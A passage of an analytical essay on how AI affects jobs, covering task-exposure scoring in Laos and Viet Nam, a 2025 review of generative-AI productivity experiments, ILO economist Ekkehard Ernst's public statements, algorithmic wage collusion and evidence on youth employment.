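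The team then needed to find out what workers in other countries do. The World Bank had asked people in 13 countries, including Laos and Viet Nam, about the skills they use at work. The team matched the American activities with these survey questions using SBERT, a language model that measures how close two texts are in meaning. They could then score each worker based on what that person had reported doing, whatever their job title.

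The average score measures how much of a job machine learning could take over, which the team called "destructive digitalization". The spread of scores within a job indicates whether machines can do some of its tasks but not others, in which case an employer is more likely to reorganize the job than to abolish it. The team called this "transformative digitalization" and expected it to benefit workers more often.

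Subsistence crop farming, the most common occupation in Laos, had a fairly low score, probably because so much of it is varied manual work. Shop assistants, textile machine operators and crop growers in Viet Nam had higher scores, but they also did a wide range of tasks, so the team expected AI to change most of these jobs without eliminating them. A significant number of Vietnamese workers were still at high risk of losing their jobs. When the team simply copied the American scores for each occupation, the results were too noisy to be useful.

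Carbonero, Davies and colleagues (2023) state in the journal version of *The impact of artificial intelligence on labor markets in developing countries* that the Vietnamese results cover only urban areas. The survey in Laos included rural areas too, so some of the difference between the countries may be a difference between urban and rural areas. The survey dates from 2012, and the scores measure only what is technically possible, not what a firm would find worth paying for.

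### Objections to the optimistic view

The strongest objection to the 2019 argument is that AI can take over work already done on computers, including in poor countries, long before it reaches people without a good internet connection. The ILO has since found, in a joint study with the World Bank, that generative AI may disrupt developing economies before it raises productivity there. Ernst, Merola and Samaan had seen part of the problem, warning that AI would remain limited in these countries without public investment in digital networks. Their case therefore depends on investment that many poor governments may struggle to afford.

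There is also some evidence against the idea that AI favours the less skilled. Georgieff and Hyee (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Employment*, compared occupations in 23 OECD countries and found no clear overall link between AI exposure and job growth. In occupations where people used computers a lot, greater exposure went with faster job growth, while in those where they used computers little, it seemed to go with weaker growth in working hours. This suggests that workers who already had digital skills gained most, although computer use is only a rough guide to skill and the study covers no low-income countries.

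Jobs in low-income countries are less likely to be affected by AI at all, according to the World Bank's *AI's impact on jobs may be smaller in developing countries*. This suggests fewer job losses, but it may also mean fewer of the gains that Ernst and colleagues hoped for. The low score for farming in Laos does not rule out such gains, because it measures which of a farmer's present tasks a machine could do and does not count advice on seeds or irrigation that the farmer never had before.

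## The 2025 review of generative AI and jobs, and Ernst's public statements

When Ernst, Merola and Samaan wrote about AI in 2019, economists had almost no data on how it affected workers. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, researchers ran experiments with generative AI, which produces text, images and code on request, and looked for its effects in job adverts and payroll records. In September 2025 the three ILO economists reviewed the results with Maria del Rio-Chanona of University College London and Ole Teutloff of the Oxford Internet Institute. Their preprint, *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025), carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the ILO's views.

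### Simple and complex tasks

The review uses the task-based approach, in which a firm gives each task to a worker or a machine, whichever is cheaper. For example, if a report takes four hours to draft and one to check, and software can draft it for almost nothing, the firm needs one hour of human work per report instead of five. It will then need less labour unless customers want at least five times as many reports.

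How pay changes depends on which task the software takes over. If drafting was the easy part of a job, the remaining work needs more expertise, so fewer people qualify and pay tends to rise. If drafting was the hard part, more people can now do the job, which tends to lower pay.

Economists used to separate routine tasks, which follow rules that a programmer can write down, from all others. Generative AI has weakened this distinction because it picks up unwritten rules from examples. So del Rio-Chanona and colleagues asked four questions about each task:

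- Does it need expertise that is hard to extract from an AI system's training data?
- Is success hard to define?
- Does failure in one part ruin the whole?
- Does it need background information, special tools or practical experience that an AI system lacks?

They called a task complex if the answer to at least three questions was yes. They scored the task in each experiment rather than the occupation, because programming, for example, can be simple or complex. But in the experiments on complex tasks, the clarity of the goal seemed to matter more than complexity, so a single complexity score may hide the most important feature of a task.

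The five researchers also compared measures of AI exposure. Frey and Osborne's forecast from the 2010s has a correlation of −0.56 with wages across American occupations, so the jobs it rates as most at risk tend to be badly paid. A 2024 measure for language models, by Eloundou and colleagues, has a correlation of +0.42. The newer measures mostly give high scores to well-paid office work, but they rank particular jobs differently, with astronomers at the top of one list and data entry clerks at the top of another. In rich countries 5.5 per cent of jobs have a high potential for substitution, compared with 0.4 per cent in low-income countries. Like the scores for Laos and Viet Nam, these measures show only what is technically possible.

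### What the experiments found

According to the review, generative AI raised productivity by 20 to 60 per cent in controlled trials and by 15 to 30 per cent in field experiments, which take place in real workplaces. The individual results vary more than these ranges suggest:

| Participants and task | Average result | Who gained most |
|---|---|---|
| 453 professionals, short writing tasks | About 40% faster, with 18% better grades | Weaker writers |
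| 95 freelance programmers, one small program | About 56% faster | Less experienced programmers |
| 227 radiologists, chest X-rays | Slower and no more accurate | Not reported |
| 758 consultants, a task that suited the AI | 40% higher quality | Below-average performers |
| 758 consultants, a task that did not suit it | 19 percentage points less accurate | No narrowing of the gap |
| 5,179 customer support agents | 15% more issues resolved per hour | Novices (30%) |
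| 640 business owners in Kenya | No average effect | Strong performers (+15% revenue; weak performers lost 8%) |

The radiologists and the Kenyan business owners fall outside the headline ranges, which are best read as typical results where AI helped. Gains were also smaller when researchers observed people at work without running an experiment. After the coding assistant GitHub Copilot came out, contributions to open-source projects rose by only 5.9 per cent, and the time developers spent coordinating rose by 8 per cent.

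On simple tasks, weaker workers usually gained most. However, most participants in the writing experiment submitted ChatGPT's text with little or no editing, which the review calls "passive pasting". If the software's draft is already good enough, an employer may question the need for a novice. On harder tasks, people had to judge which suggestions to follow. The Kenyan owners who lost money tended to take generic advice, such as lowering prices, while the successful ones asked about their own problems and found, for instance, a better detergent for a car wash.

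AI can also improve each person's work while making a group worse. The review explains this with a formula for guesses of an unknown number:

(c − θ)² = average of (sᵢ − θ)² − average of (sᵢ − c)².

Here θ is the true number, sᵢ is each person's guess and c is the average guess. The left side is the group's error, and the right side is the average individual error minus the diversity of the guesses. If the true number is 10 and two people guess 8 and 14, their average individual error is 10, the diversity is 9 and the group's error is 1. If both ask the same AI system and guess 12, the average individual error falls to 4, but the diversity falls to 0 and the group's error rises to 4. Ernst calls AI's tendency to produce similar answers "regression to the mean". In an extreme case, only 6 per cent of ChatGPT's ideas for a toy were unique, while all of the ideas that people had without it were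 unique.

The review lists several limits. The experiments are short and cannot show how a whole labour market will respond. Most used OpenAI's models, often GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, which are much weaker than the systems of late 2026. Most also used simple, well-defined tasks. The summary puts the share at over 70 per cent and the main text gives 13 of 18, but the tables list 13 of 19, or 68 per cent. Very little of the research covers poor countries, about which Ernst and his ILO colleagues had been most hopeful.

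### Freelancers, Danish employees and young Americans

The largest losses of work in the review are on online labour markets, where clients hire freelancers for short jobs. Teutloff and colleagues analysed about 3 million job posts from January 2021 to September 2023. Demand for writing and translation fell 20 to 50 per cent below its expected trend. Demand for machine learning skills rose by 24 per cent, and demand for people to build chatbots nearly tripled. But even in fields where AI complemented workers, clients wanted fewer novices. Freelancers have little job security, so their market reacts faster than ordinary employment and is only a rough guide to it.

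In Denmark, by contrast, Humlum and Vestergaard found no effect on earnings or recorded hours. They surveyed about 25,000 workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI, linked the answers to official records, and could rule out effects larger than about 1 per cent. Chatbots had saved workers only about 3 per cent of their time. This is strong evidence against a rapid upheaval in Denmark up to 2024, but workers' earnings and hours are weak evidence about graduates whom firms never hired.

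The review's summary merges two studies of the United States into one incorrect account, as the body of the review shows. It states that companies adopting AI cut hiring of junior employees aged 22 to 25 by 13 per cent, and that graduates of mid-tier universities were hit hardest. The conclusion repeats the hiring claim.

The 13 per cent figure comes from the original 2025 version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, a study of American payroll records. It refers to a relative fall in employment, not hiring, among people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. The study compares occupations rather than companies that do and don't adopt AI. The claims about adopting companies and mid-tier graduates come from *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2025), which used online résumés and job adverts from more than 280,000 firms. Hosseini and Lichtinger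 counted a firm as an adopter if it had advertised for someone to build generative AI into its work. According to the latest version of their paper, junior employment at these firms fell by about 9 per cent relative to other firms after six quarters, while senior employment kept growing.

A fall in employment can require a much larger percentage fall in hiring. Suppose that firms employ 100 young people, and that 30 leave and 30 join each year. To end the year with 13 fewer through slower hiring alone, the firms would have to hire 17 people instead of 30, a cut of 43 per cent. Both studies found that slower hiring, not dismissals, caused most of the decline in employment. The review is therefore right that hiring fell, but its figure for the fall is wrong.

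### Ernst's interviews in 2025 and 2026

Ernst sounded calmer in public. In December 2025 he told the Chinese business news service Yicai that people tended to overestimate AI's effect on jobs (Chen, *AI's Impact on Jobs Is Overstated, ILO Chief Economist Says*). He said that forecasts made 10 to 15 years earlier had predicted that 40 to 50 per cent of jobs would be affected, but that no such drastic change had appeared. He said AI was making it harder for young software engineers to get started, but he considered this a relatively minor case. In general, he expected AI to change jobs more than replace them.

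The failure of the old forecasts is weak evidence about generative AI. Frey and Osborne estimated what machines might be able to do over a couple of decades, so their deadline has not passed, and they were writing about earlier technology. Ernst argues more convincingly that new technologies usually take a long time to affect employment because companies have to reorganize around them. This delay would also explain why productivity growth remained slow.

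Ernst told Yicai that governments should protect people rather than particular jobs. He said that trying to preserve every job was neither realistic nor desirable, but that workers needed social protection while they moved to new ones. He also said that the labour shortages of a year earlier had disappeared and that employment was growing more slowly. He still predicted that economic growth would probably accelerate by 2027, once businesses had adjusted to new technology and geopolitical shocks.

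In March 2026 Ernst said in Beijing that the world was not "anywhere close to major disruption of labour markets" (Yang, *AI ‘collusion’ forcing down wages a bigger threat than job-stealing robots*). He cited a study by the AI company Anthropic, which found that firms used AI for far fewer tasks than it could in theory perform. Regulation, the difficulty of connecting AI to existing systems and the need for human oversight were holding firms back. These appear to be Ernst's latest public remarks on AI and jobs.

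Such obstacles delay job losses but do not rule them out, and they may not protect people looking for a first job. The decline that Hosseini and Lichtinger measured began in early 2023, soon after ChatGPT's release and before most firms could have automated much. They suggest that firms stopped hiring for roles they expected to automate later, although their data cannot test this directly. If they are right, hiring can fall well before a firm starts using AI, and it could recover if firms have expected too much of the technology.

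### Algorithmic collusion over wages

Ernst told his Beijing audience that the greater danger was algorithmic collusion, the coordination of prices or wages through software, which could quietly erode pay and workplace safety. This can happen most simply when competitors share a supplier. Suppose every hospital in a city buys pay-setting software from the same company and gives it confidential payroll data. A nurse is worth 40 dollars an hour to each hospital. If the hospitals compete, each has a reason to outbid the others, and pay rises towards 40 dollars. If the software recommends 30 dollars to all of them, a nurse who turns down one offer will find the same offer elsewhere, even if no manager has spoken to a rival.

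Separate programs could reach a similar result. A program that sets pay by trial and error may learn that rival programs quickly match any raise, so the raise costs money and attracts no workers. It then stops offering raises. Competition law is hard to apply to such cases because it usually requires some kind of agreement between firms.

This goes beyond the 2019 warning by Ernst and his colleagues that software could predict the lowest wage each applicant would accept. An applicant could escape that by finding a better offer, but collusion removes that option. It also fits Ernst's long-standing view that many employers have the power to hold wages down. The minimum wage he defended in 2014 would also help, since software cannot push pay below a legal floor.

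Most of the evidence concerns prices. In 2020 the economist Emilio Calvano and three colleagues showed that simple pricing programs in a simulated market learned to charge more than the competitive price without communicating. In 2024 the US Department of Justice sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents, for helping landlords coordinate through shared private data. The closest case on wages, which did not involve AI, dates from 2022, when the department accused several large poultry companies of exchanging pay data through a consultancy to hold down plant workers' wages.

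These cases show that the danger is real, but not that it is greater than the danger of job losses. American payroll data do not show collusion either. In the occupations most exposed to AI, employers have adjusted the number of young people they employ rather than their base pay. This is only indirect evidence, because pay-setting software could hold down wages in any occupation, including nursing and warehouse work. Ernst's concern about working conditions has stronger support. del Rio-Chanona and colleagues cite research that links software for assigning and monitoring work to closer surveillance, more intense work and less autonomy.

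### Young workers and entry-level jobs

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, warned in May 2025 that unemployment could rise rapidly because a significant share of entry-level jobs might disappear. The review mentions this warning in a footnote. Ernst acknowledged in Beijing that AI was affecting entry-level roles, but said that young people's difficulties were "mostly related to the current economic slowdown". He pointed out that youth unemployment in China, at 16.1 per cent for people aged 16 to 24, was lower than in some European countries, where it could exceed 20 per cent. This comparison does little to support his view, because China's rate could be lower than theirs and still be higher than it would have been without AI.

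The ILO's own report on young people, published in August 2026, gives Ernst some support. Global youth unemployment rose from 12.3 per cent in 2023 to 12.4 per cent, or 67 million people, in 2025. The causes the ILO identified include slower growth, geopolitical tensions, AI's effects on entry-level jobs and employers demanding experience even for a first job, according to UN News' *After post-pandemic improvement, youth unemployment is rising again* (2026). Youth unemployment also rose in North Africa, where generative AI is unlikely to be the main reason.

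The increase in youth unemployment was largest in North America, from 8.3 to 9.8 per cent. Adult unemployment fell slightly worldwide, according to Kanth (2026), in *ILO*. In the richest countries, young people who had left school after the secondary level faced the greatest obstacles, and their situation worsened about as much as that of university graduates. Graduates might be expected to do worse if AI were the main cause, since they are more likely to want the office jobs that AI can partly do, but many school leavers start in clerical work, which is also highly exposed. Millard (2026), in *World youth unemployment rate rose last year*, reported that Sukti Dasgupta, an ILO director, said it was too soon to speak of causality but that "the coincidence is quite real".

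The ILO estimated that 6.1 per cent of the jobs held by people aged 15 to 29 are in the occupations most exposed to AI. If a tenth of those jobs disappeared, 5.6 million young workers would have to find other work, become unemployed or leave the labour force, according to *Global youth unemployment rises amid sluggish job creation and looming AI risk* (Le Poidevin, 2026). This is a scenario, not a forecast, and the jobs lost would be about 0.6 per cent of those held by that age group. The losses would be painful, mostly in rich countries, but far from a collapse. The 5.6 million figure depends on the assumption that a tenth of the most exposed jobs would disappear, and the news reports give no basis for that assumption.

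More recent American data are harder to reconcile with Ernst's calm view. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) extended their payroll study to June 2026. Since November 2022, employment of people aged 22 to 25 had fallen by about 11 per cent in the more exposed occupations and grown by about 10 per cent in the less exposed ones. Employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the less exposed ones, up from a gap of 15 per cent in July 2025. Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and young workers' losses were concentrated in occupations where people used AI to replace tasks rather than assist with them.

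The slowdown that Ernst blamed does not easily explain this pattern. The gap kept widening long after interest rates had peaked, and it remained when the three economists left out technology firms and computer occupations. But it shrinks when they account for education, and some of the differences between occupations predate ChatGPT. It is also larger in their sample than in national surveys. In their summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) add that estimates which account for each firm's overall hiring, as the original 13 per cent did, have become more sensitive to technical choices. They present all their figures as descriptions, not as proof that AI caused the decline.

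Ernst has so far been right about the labour market as a whole. Total employment in the payroll sample rose by about 6 per cent between November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4 per cent even in the most exposed fifth of occupations. In October 2026, Goodger and Wierzbicka (2026), in *The EU Needs Dedicated Capacity to Track AI’s Impact on Jobs*, still found little sign of immediate displacement in aggregate data. The rapid rise in unemployment that Amodei feared has not happened. Amodei's concern about entry-level jobs has held up better, and Ernst seems to have understated the trouble in software engineering when he described it as relatively minor.

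This also complicates Ernst's advice to protect people and not jobs. Unemployment insurance and retraining schemes often help people who have lost a job. If AI mainly reduces hiring, many of the people it harms will never have had the job, and they may not qualify for benefits that depend on past work. Protecting them would mean offering support that does not require a work history, or helping employers to keep training beginners whose first tasks a machine can already do.
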